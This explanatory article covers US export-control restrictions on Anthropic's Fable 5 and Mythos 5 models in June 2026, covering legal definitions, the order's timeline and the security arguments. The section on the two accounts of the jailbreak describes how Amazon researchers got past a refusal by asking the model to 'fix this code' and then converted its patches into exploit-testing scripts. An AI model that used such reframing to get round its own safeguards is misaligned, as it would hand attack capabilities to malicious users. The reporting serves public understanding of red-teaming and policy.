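# US-person access restrictions on advanced AI models: rationale, legal basis and enforcement

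## What a US-person restriction is and who counts as a US person

A US-person restriction on an AI model bars everyone except US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected immigrants from using or working on the model without a government licence. The US Commerce Department imposed the first such restriction on 12 June 2026. It covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic, which then switched both off for all its customers. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June. GigaLaw's *Commerce Department Lifts Restrictions on Anthropic's AI Models* reports that the department told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence to export either model.

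The order took the terms "US person" and "foreign person" from export control law, which has long distinguished between the two. Their technical meanings differ from everyday usage, and much of the press coverage in June got them wrong.

### Export controls and licences

Export controls are rules that require a government's permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge leave the country or reach certain people. In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons, the Treasury runs economic sanctions, and the Commerce Department handles "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under a 2018 statute, the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). Under ECRA's *Definitions* section in the U.S. Code, "export" covers both sending an item abroad and releasing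 technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the second a deemed export. For example, a company that shows a controlled chip design to a visiting engineer in Texas has, for legal purposes, exported it to the engineer's home country.

According to the National Law Review, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licence is an official authorisation to export, re-export or transfer a restricted item. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it. The exporter applies to BIS, which consults other agencies before deciding. GAO, the audit office of Congress, has examined this process because some members doubt that BIS has enough staff for its workload. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Most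 licence requirements come from published rules, but BIS can also send a single company an "is-informed letter", such as the June order, to tell it that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction.

Those numbers affect what "unless the government grants a licence" can mean in practice. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The comparison is rough because one application can name several people, but a process that handles some tens of thousands of cases a year could not cover all the foreign users of a consumer product. A licence requirement is in effect a ban for those users, although a laboratory with a few dozen foreign engineers could realistically seek licences for them, if slowly.

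### Who is a foreign person

Section 772.1 of the EAR, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, defines a "foreign person" as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a "protected individual". A company or other organisation is a foreign person if it is neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there. Foreign governments and international organisations are also foreign persons. The same entry lists "foreign national" as a synonym, so Anthropic's phrase "any foreign national" covers the same people as "foreign person" in the export rules.

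The term "protected individual" comes from a law against hiring discrimination, 8 U.S.C. § 1324b(a)(3). It covers citizens and nationals, permanent residents, a small class of temporary residents, refugees, and people granted asylum in the United States. Someone whose asylum claim is still pending does not qualify on that ground. The definition also excludes immigrants who fail to apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. Many long-settled green-card holders fall under this exclusion, but they still count as US persons because the EAR list permanent residents separately, whether or not they ever apply for citizenship.

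Section 772.1 also defines "U.S. person", and someone can be both a US person and a foreign person. For certain sections of the EAR, a US person includes "any person in the United States". An engineer in Seattle on an H-1B visa (a temporary work visa for skilled staff) is therefore a US person under those sections, but a foreign person when her employer wants to show her controlled technology. The broad definition of "U.S. person" mostly determines whose conduct the rules bind, while the definition of "foreign person" determines who may receive something. In arguments over access to AI models, "US person" almost always means anyone who is not a foreign person.

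The table below shows who could receive a controlled model without a licence under a US-person restriction and under two rules that people confuse with it. The last column assumes a licence requirement for China alone, applied as BIS ordinarily applies its rules.

| Person or company | US persons only | US citizens only | Licence rule for China only |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen living in Beijing | Yes | Yes | No, because the model would go to China |
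| Chinese citizen with a green card, living in Ohio | Yes | No | Yes |
| Refugee admitted to the United States | Yes | No | Yes |
| Indian engineer in Seattle on an H-1B visa | No | No | Yes |
| Chinese student at a US university | No | No | No |
| Dual citizen of the United States and France, living in Boston | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese-born engineer, now a British citizen, on a US work visa | No | No | Yes |
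| US-incorporated subsidiary of a Japanese firm | Yes, as a company | A citizenship test does not fit a company | Yes |

The definition of a US person doesn't depend on where someone lives, so a US citizen in Beijing is still a US person, and a restriction based only on that status would not apply to her. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June letter went further, requiring a licence for sending the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). On their face, the words "any destination worldwide" covered an export to Beijing even if the recipient was American. Anthropic's summary of the order left this out and mentioned only foreign nationals.

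Temporary permission to live or work in the United States does not make someone a US person. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013 and remain on the bureau's website, classify tourists, students, scholars, businesspeople and diplomats as foreign persons. An engineer on an H-1B visa can work at the same American company for ten years and still be a foreign person until they receive a green card.

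Anyone who holds US citizenship is a US person, even if they are also a citizen of another country. For someone with two foreign nationalities, BIS generally goes by the most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it treats an Indian who has become British as British. If the answer is unclear, BIS looks at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties. The State Department's arms rules are stricter. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that a release under them counts as an export to every country where the person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency. The nationality BIS settles on determines which country it considers when reviewing a licence application, but doesn't affect whether a US-person restriction applies, since someone with two foreign nationalities is a foreign person either way.

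A company's status depends on where it is incorporated, regardless of who owns it. A Japanese firm's American subsidiary is not a foreign person. Its parent in Tokyo is a foreign person, as is any employee of the subsidiary who lacks US citizenship, a green card or protected status. The subsidiary could therefore hold an account for a restricted model that some of its own employees were not allowed to use.

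### Citizens only, and bans on particular countries

June's reporting got the second and third rows of the table wrong. Nordqvist (2026), in *Anthropic told to shut down flagship AI models for foreign users*, wrote that only "American citizens will be allowed to see or use" the models. Howard (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos, Fable blocked after US bans foreign use* for the German broadcaster DW, described a "ban on access for non-US citizens", and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* for Fortune, wrote of the company's "non-citizen employees". All three descriptions include green-card holders and refugees, whom the order did not cover as foreign persons. A Harvard Law Review blog essay, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, makes the opposite error by describing foreign persons as people who are not "lawful residents or citizens". Because it omits the word "permanent",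 that description would not treat the H-1B engineer as a foreign person.

Some employers have broken the law against hiring discrimination because they misread the export rules. After its investigators found such cases, the Department of Justice published *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), which tells companies to make clear to applicants that "U.S. persons include more than U.S. citizens". The department's *Justice Department Secures Agreement with General Motors* reports that one such investigation ended in a settlement with the carmaker, which the department had found to have discriminated against non-citizens. An AI company that read "foreign national" as newspapers use it, to mean anyone who is not a US citizen, would lock out staff and customers whom the rule allows in, and could break the hiring law too.

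Unlike a US-person restriction, a ban on particular countries treats foreigners differently depending on their country. Export rules usually depend on the destination. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports Licensing Guidelines*, a company needs a licence to release technology to a foreign person only if it would need one to export the same technology to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A company that can send a design to London without a licence can therefore share it with a British engineer in California. Other national-security rules also target particular countries. The Justice Department's rule on bulk personal data, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), is aimed at "countries of concern" and "covered persons", and does not target most of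 the world's population.

A US-person restriction applies to everyone without US-person status, whatever their nationality, so it treats a British engineer the same as a Chinese student. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says that a worldwide requirement on the grounds Commerce gave is "without precedent". Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted by Kahn, objected that the same administration was willing to sell advanced AI chips to China while it barred Britain from American models. Whether or not it has a security rationale, a restriction this broad is clearly a much larger measure than a ban on an adversary. It also excludes more people inside the United States, such as an Indian engineer in Seattle without US-person status, whom a rule aimed only at China would let in. Both kinds of rule allow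 access to a Chinese citizen with a green card.

### What a restriction can cover

So far, "access to a model" has meant possessing its weights, using it over the internet, or working on building it. A government could restrict any one of these without restricting the others.

Weights are the numbers that a model learns during training. Harvard Law Review notes that the weights and the model's architecture together make up the whole working model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can therefore run it without a provider that can monitor or refuse their use, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Earlier American policy focused on weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration declined to enforce, controlled the weights of certain models but, as Mayer Brown points out, not the models themselves. A US-person restriction comes too late for an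 open-weight model, because its developer has already published the weights for anyone to download.

Nearly all customers use a model like Fable through hosted access, in which the weights stay on the provider's servers. The user sends a prompt, receives an answer, and never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The provider can end this access at any moment. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and announced the shutdown that night. Hosted access also spreads in ways that weights do not, because many people reach a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's client advice, warns that compliance covers not only people who log in directly but also internal tools, coding environments and automated agents that pass prompts to the model in the background.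 A customer with an office in Canada may have foreign persons using a restricted model without knowing which model they are using.

Development work means the training, testing and maintenance that a company's own staff carry out. Some of them handle the weights and source code, and they pick up know-how that isn't written down in any file. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave this as its reason for reviewing foreign staff, saying there is "no more effective way" to disclose sensitive technical information than working side by side in a laboratory. However, the category overlaps with hosted access. An Anthropic accountant who asks Fable to tidy a spreadsheet is an employee but has only a user's access, so there would be little reason for a rule meant to protect know-how to cover her.

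The June order made no such distinctions. It required a licence for any export of the two models it named. Mayer Brown concludes that, read broadly, this covered both customers abroad and foreign engineers inside the company. Commerce began to treat these groups differently two weeks later. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos* quotes a letter of 26 June in which Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", for those partners' foreign employees and for Anthropic's own. Other foreign persons still needed a licence, so for those few days a foreign engineer's access to Mythos 5 depended on her employer. The letter gave no exemption for Fable 5.

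## The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model but have different safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and patching flaws in important software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. The safety of the public release therefore depended on how well the classifiers kept ordinary users from using the underlying model's hacking skills.

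Officials were uneasy before the launch. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations, many overseas, that were to get access to an earlier Mythos model. The administration approved the list, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If so, part of the government wanted an order of this kind before anyone reported a jailbreak.

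It's unclear how far the government had agreed to the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports a weaker claim from a source close to the company, that Anthropic had notified the government several times and the government did not object.

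### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

The report that set off the order came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way of getting Fable to do what its safeguards should block, and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about another subject, according to two sources familiar with Amazon who spoke to Herrera and Nolan. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models.

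Other reports complicate this story. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's part when a House committee questioned him in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said in testimony reported by S&P Global (2026), attributing it to the government's own evaluation of the risks.

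An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called the company at 1 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm. Some later accounts, including one by the law firm Spencer Fane, describe the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the order, but on Axios' timeline that deadline had passed almost three hours before the letter arrived. According to Anthropic, the order took effect immediately. Users lost access at about 10 pm.

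In his letter, Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach. According to the Reuters story in Dawn, he also warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Both accounts can be accurate, since Lutnick could have identified this category of risk, which matches one of the export provisions cited in the letter, without explaining what about these models had raised it.

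Anthropic said it had to switch the models off for everyone because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. A US official's account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) suggests that the government intended this outcome. According to the official, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already argued from outside that officials wanted to stop the deployment for Americans too and used export controls to do so.

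If that account is right, the one US-person restriction the government has imposed on an AI model was in practice a general recall, because Americans never used Fable while foreigners were locked out. The episode is good evidence of what happens when a company cannot apply such a restriction, but it provides very little evidence of how well one would work if a company could.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

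David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, published the administration's version on X the next day. He said he believed it to be true after talking to people inside and outside government. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces much of it, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares it with Anthropic's version. The table combines the two versions with what unnamed people on each side told reporters.

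| Question | Sacks and administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the jailbreak open up? | The "operability of a cyber weapon" | A few minor, already known flaws, which other public models also find |
| What did officials ask for? | A fix or a withdrawal, and Amodei refused | Removal of both models within 90 minutes |
| Did Anthropic have warning? | Officials spent hours on Friday asking it to cooperate | The government had not previously told it of a national security threat |
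| Why did the order follow? | As a reluctant last resort, because Anthropic put its consumer product before safety | Because of a "misunderstanding" about a narrow jailbreak |

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and described it in a blog post. According to *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026), she wrote that Amazon's researchers gave Fable software with known vulnerabilities. Fable refused to review the code for security issues but wrote patches when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then turned the patches by hand into scripts for testing them. The model has to find a flaw before it can patch it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses. Moussouris nonetheless considered this ordinary defensive work.

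*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said the worry was Fable's ability to write "proofs of concept", programs that show a flaw can be exploited. Anthropic's 12 June statement mentioned only finding and fixing flaws. In its 30 June post, the company acknowledged that in one case Fable had also produced code demonstrating an exploit. It added that every other model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration, and that three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities.

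About 100 security professionals made a similar case in an open letter asking the government to rescind the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The published evidence favours Anthropic on whether Amazon's prompts got anything out of Fable that rival models would have withheld, but much of it comes from Anthropic's own tests or from an expert Anthropic chose.

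The administration was worried about more than what Amazon's researchers had got the model to do. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. On that view, a flaw in Fable's safeguards matters because of the capabilities it could expose, even if the first people to exploit it obtained only something minor. Anthropic replies that most such flaws do not expose those capabilities. It deliberately blocks many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it says Amazon's technique got through only to that margin. No tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, though Anthropic expects that someone eventually will.

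The main disagreement is over whether to judge a jailbreak by what it has produced or by what it suggests about the safeguards. Anthropic later published a draft severity scale that takes the first approach. The first step is to assess how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. If it adds nothing, scoring stops and the finding counts as informational. Based on Anthropic's description of Amazon's report, the June jailbreak would probably count as informational. An official who shared Sacks's view would have reason to reject such a scale.

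Whether Anthropic "refused" depends partly on how the word is used. Nolan, citing Politico, reports that Amodei argued on several calls that the bypass was narrow, and nobody disputes that the models stayed available until the letter came. An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Moussouris thought that nothing could stop the technique and that any attempt to do so would weaken the model for defenders. By the end of June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. This shows that she was wrong on the first point, but Anthropic admitted that the classifier also flags more harmless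 coding requests, which confirms the second.

Each side also had reasons to doubt the other's motives. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after the company sought limits on military use of its models, and Anthropic was fighting that label in court. Sacks denied that this dispute was connected to the order, but Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth greeted the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Anthropic was in an awkward position too. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Amodei had published an essay on 10 June calling for mandatory outside testing of frontier models. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it objected to the lack of a transparent process grounded in technical facts.

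### The unpublished evidence

Most of the public record comes from Anthropic, which issued a statement on the day of the order, a longer account on 30 June and then the draft severity scale. The government's side consists of posts on X by Sacks and Lutnick, Kessler's testimony, and remarks by unnamed officials. Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Commerce has not officially published the 12 June letter, although Bloomberg obtained a copy. Rasser, writing in late July, still listed the technical details of the jailbreak, and whether any third party had validated them, among the things that were unclear.

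Amazon's report is also not public, and the company says it does not discuss such matters with outsiders. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests, and Kessler said that such assessments are the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within Commerce. The official said CAISI and the NSA told Anthropic that its first changes to the safeguards were not good enough, whereas Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". The government's test results would help to settle this discrepancy. The safeguards could be strong overall and still have one gap that worries an agency, but outsiders cannot check whether that is what happened.

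The most weakly supported claim is that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Mythos. Semafor reported this, citing an unnamed source, and Nolan notes that the evidence for it was unclear. Anthropic responded that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak, and that the company blocks use of its products from inside China. The claim matters because the jailbreak alone does not explain a rule based on nationality, since a jailbreak works just as well for an American as for a foreigner.

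### The trusted-partner list

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan, but contacts continued. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. On 26 June, Lutnick sent the letter that exempted "trusted partners" for Mythos 5, on the ground that adequate safeguards were now in place. He listed the partners in Annex A to the letter.

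The list covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic described them as organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that it was unclear at the time which institutions were on the list. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

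The 26 June letter replaced a test of each person's status with a test of their employer. Suppose two Indian engineers on work visas do the same job at different American banks, only one of which is on the list. The engineer at the listed bank could use Mythos 5, but the other would need a licence. The exemption, as Semafor quotes it, does not distinguish between nationalities, so it would also have covered a Chinese employee of the listed bank. It mentions only employees, so it is unclear whether contractors were covered.

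The list also affected Americans. The June order had never barred US citizens from using Mythos 5, but Anthropic restored the model only to the approved organisations, so citizens whose employers were not among them remained shut out. A company can check a list of institutional customers much more easily than it can check the passports of everyone who logs in. However, the government then has to rely on each employer to know its own staff, and everyone outside the approved organisations goes without access, whatever their nationality. That may be tolerable for a specialist security tool, but it would not suit a consumer product like Fable 5.

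### Withdrawal, and the models since

When Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, his letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists them from a copy seen by Reuters: Anthropic would look for security risks and address them proactively, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Frenkel and Swanson reported that Commerce reserved the right to "reevaluate" its decision if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

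Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments the same day. It promised to give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to provide staff to help test them. It also promised to share information quickly about serious jailbreaks, set aside people and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry. Anthropic says some of this continues work it was already doing.

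Neither list contains a promise to check anyone's nationality. The government lifted its restriction on foreign persons in return for better safeguards and closer cooperation, which fits the view that foreign users were never the main problem. Officials' exact reasons for lifting it are less certain. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) found no clear explanation on the day, while the official who spoke to Axios described agency heads gradually approving Anthropic's changes.

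Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 came back more slowly. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government over access for the remaining Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad, even though it no longer needed a licence to supply them.

No public report up to early December 2026 describes a similar order against a later model. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in late June, but it did so at the government's request. Commerce's new export rule in November covers sales of AI chips (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*) and does not restrict who may use a model. BIS still has the power, however. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary testing scheme that President Trump set up on 2 June. Such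 letters are private. The public learned of the June order within hours because Anthropic had to explain to its customers why Fable had vanished, and an order against a model still in testing might go unnoticed.

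## The security case for limiting access by nationality

In his June letter, Lutnick warned of military intelligence users in a few hostile states but barred every foreign person. Harvard Law Review calls it odd that Commerce restricted all foreigners under section 744.22 of the EAR, which deals with military intelligence users from a defined set of countries. Most of the broader arguments for a US-person restriction have the same problem, because they give reasons to keep some people away from a powerful model that rarely apply to, for example, a British engineer.

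### The arguments for keeping foreigners out

Officials based their argument on the risk of cyber attack. A model that finds flaws in software and writes working exploits could let a hostile intelligence service or a criminal gang break into banks and hospitals faster than their staff can repair the flaws. The government cannot reverse this later because, as Hoefer (2026) writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) opposes the controls but accepts that a model like Mythos, if its guardrails failed, could give a hostile actor real advantages against fragile financial and infrastructure systems. If the argument is right, the people locked out should mount fewer or weaker attacks while the restriction lasts. The argument justifies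 excluding intelligence services, criminals and anyone who works for them, and it applies equally to American and Russian criminals.

A restriction might also preserve America's lead in AI. President Trump delayed an executive order on AI testing because he didn't want to threaten that lead, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Marta Granados Hernández, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, sees a logic in moving from chips to models. Controls on chips have achieved less than Washington hoped, because China found other ways to get computing power and train capable models. The United States can still try to keep rivals from using the best models, even if it can't stop them from building good ones. On this argument, the gap between American and foreign AI will widen, or at least close more slowly. Of all the arguments for restriction,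 this one applies most naturally to allies, since a French or Canadian AI company is a competitor too. But the reason for restricting allies is then largely commercial, and it conflicts with the American effort to get as many allies as possible to build on US technology, which Froman describes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*.

A narrower argument is that restricting access should slow rival laboratories that train their own models on another model's answers, a practice known as distillation. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, raised the possibility of distillation when reporting a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic has also given distillation as a reason for refusing Chinese-owned customers. This argument justifies excluding AI developers and the companies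 that front for them, but not other foreign users, such as a hospital in Toronto.

A defender of the order could also cite the reach of American courts, which neither Lutnick's letter, as reported, nor Sacks's account mentions. An AI company can close a malicious user's account, but it can't arrest anyone. American prosecutors can search the home and freeze the bank account of someone in Ohio, but can do very little to someone in Shenzhen. If every user had something to lose in an American court, fewer might risk misuse. However, the courts' reach depends on where people and their assets are, which nationality doesn't determine. A rule based on that reach would admit an Indian engineer in Seattle, whom a US-person restriction bars, and might exclude an American in Beijing, whom the restriction admits. It would probably also admit people in Britain and Canada, which have extradition treaties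 with the United States.

The last argument is that a provider can't see what a user intends, and a rule based on a recorded fact about the person spares it from guessing. *'Dangerous' AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* quotes Anthropic as writing, when it launched the two models, that "the same queries that are beneficial in the hands of cybersecurity professionals" could be dangerous coming from malicious actors. A request to find the weak point in a payment system looks the same whether it comes from the bank's own tester or from a thief. Hoefer argues that officials, too, will tend towards broader tests that are easier to administer, because judging whether a model adds to what an adversary already has takes deep, current knowledge.

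This is a good argument for having a clear rule, but it doesn't show that the rule should be based on nationality. A rule that only vetted security firms may use Mythos would also be clear. Nationality is the right criterion only if it tracks harmful intent reasonably well and companies can check it. Anthropic said in June that it could not check users' nationality.

### Why not just bar a few countries?

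The best argument for restricting access beyond China is the risk of diversion, export officials' term for an item going to a permitted buyer and ending up with a forbidden one. In a post quoted by Fox Business, Lutnick cited the bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models when he withdrew the controls. If diversion is easy, a ban on China alone will fail because the models can reach China through any country not on the list.

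There is evidence that companies can easily get around country-based controls by using foreign subsidiaries. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military. This was legal because export law did not restrict such subsidiaries' access to AI. Spyware vendors have used foreign subsidiaries in this way for years. When tighter Israeli export controls constrained the vendor QuaDream, it set up a subsidiary abroad to reach European customers.

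However, these cases support a test of a customer's ownership and control rather than nationality. Well before the June order, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places Anthropic does not serve, such as China. The company reasoned that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or help intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. Under this rule, a Singapore unit of Alibaba loses access but a British bank does not. Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping the bank as a customer, but the Atlantic Council, which has no models to sell, similarly recommends tracing owners through the whole chain of resellers, tracking key individuals, and working with allies.

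A US-person restriction also has a loophole, because it ignores who owns a company. A Chinese-owned subsidiary organised in Delaware could let its American staff, though not its foreign staff, use the restricted model. This loophole is smaller than the one in Singapore, because it excludes foreign staff and the subsidiary is within reach of American courts. But a determined parent company would only have to move its front office to the United States to use it.

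The remaining argument for a worldwide bar is speed. In an emergency, officials may not know which foreign customers are fronts, and they can bar them all and then make exceptions more quickly than they can draw up a list of suspects. This is a reasonable defence of a bar that lasts days or weeks, but not of a standing rule. Lutnick himself didn't treat the bar as a standing rule. According to Granados Hernández, he proposed at the G7 summit in France that "trusted partners" among other countries get privileged access to the newest models.

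### How much time a restriction buys

Whatever its scope, a restriction only helps while the people it shuts out have nothing as good to use instead. A rough way to put this is:

benefit = share of harmful users stopped × extra harm each could do with the restricted model × time until an open-weight model matches it

The three factors multiply, so if any of them is close to zero, the others hardly matter. For example, even a perfectly enforced ban on a model achieves nothing if an equally capable one is available on the open internet.

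The third factor is the best measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a broad index of ability. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used a different index and found an average lag of four months for the early part of the year.

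The lag in hacking ability is longer. In October, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that the best open model at the time, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In the summer, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, had found a slightly shorter lag. It tested two open models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. The two models trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

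AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the open model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Moonshot had said that it cut hacking data before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro from 4 November, 148 days later. The June order lasted 18 days, but even if it had stayed in force and worked perfectly, it would have delayed access to a comparable model by a little under five months.

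The table multiplies three such windows by three guesses at the share of harmful users a restriction stops. Each result is the average delay, in months, across everyone who would misuse the model.

| Share of harmful users stopped | Overall ability (3 months) | Mythos 5 on AISI's networks (5 months) | Hacking ability, Epoch AI's estimate (6.5 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
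| 90% | 2.7 | 4.5 | 5.9 |

The low guess would fit foreign intelligence services, which have the means to pose as Americans, and the high guess would fit casual criminals. This is a problem for the argument based on cyber attacks, because the users officials feared most in June are probably the hardest to stop.

The table also assumes that the restriction begins on the day of release. An order that took effect three months later would preserve none of the lead in overall ability and about half of the lead in hacking. BIS took an average of 62 days to process licence applications in 2025, so even an allied company that applied on the day of release would wait through two thirds of a three-month lead.

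These estimates may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public scores may overstate open models' abilities. Even the longest of these estimates is under a year, so a rule that takes a year to write would arrive after open models had caught up with the model that prompted it.

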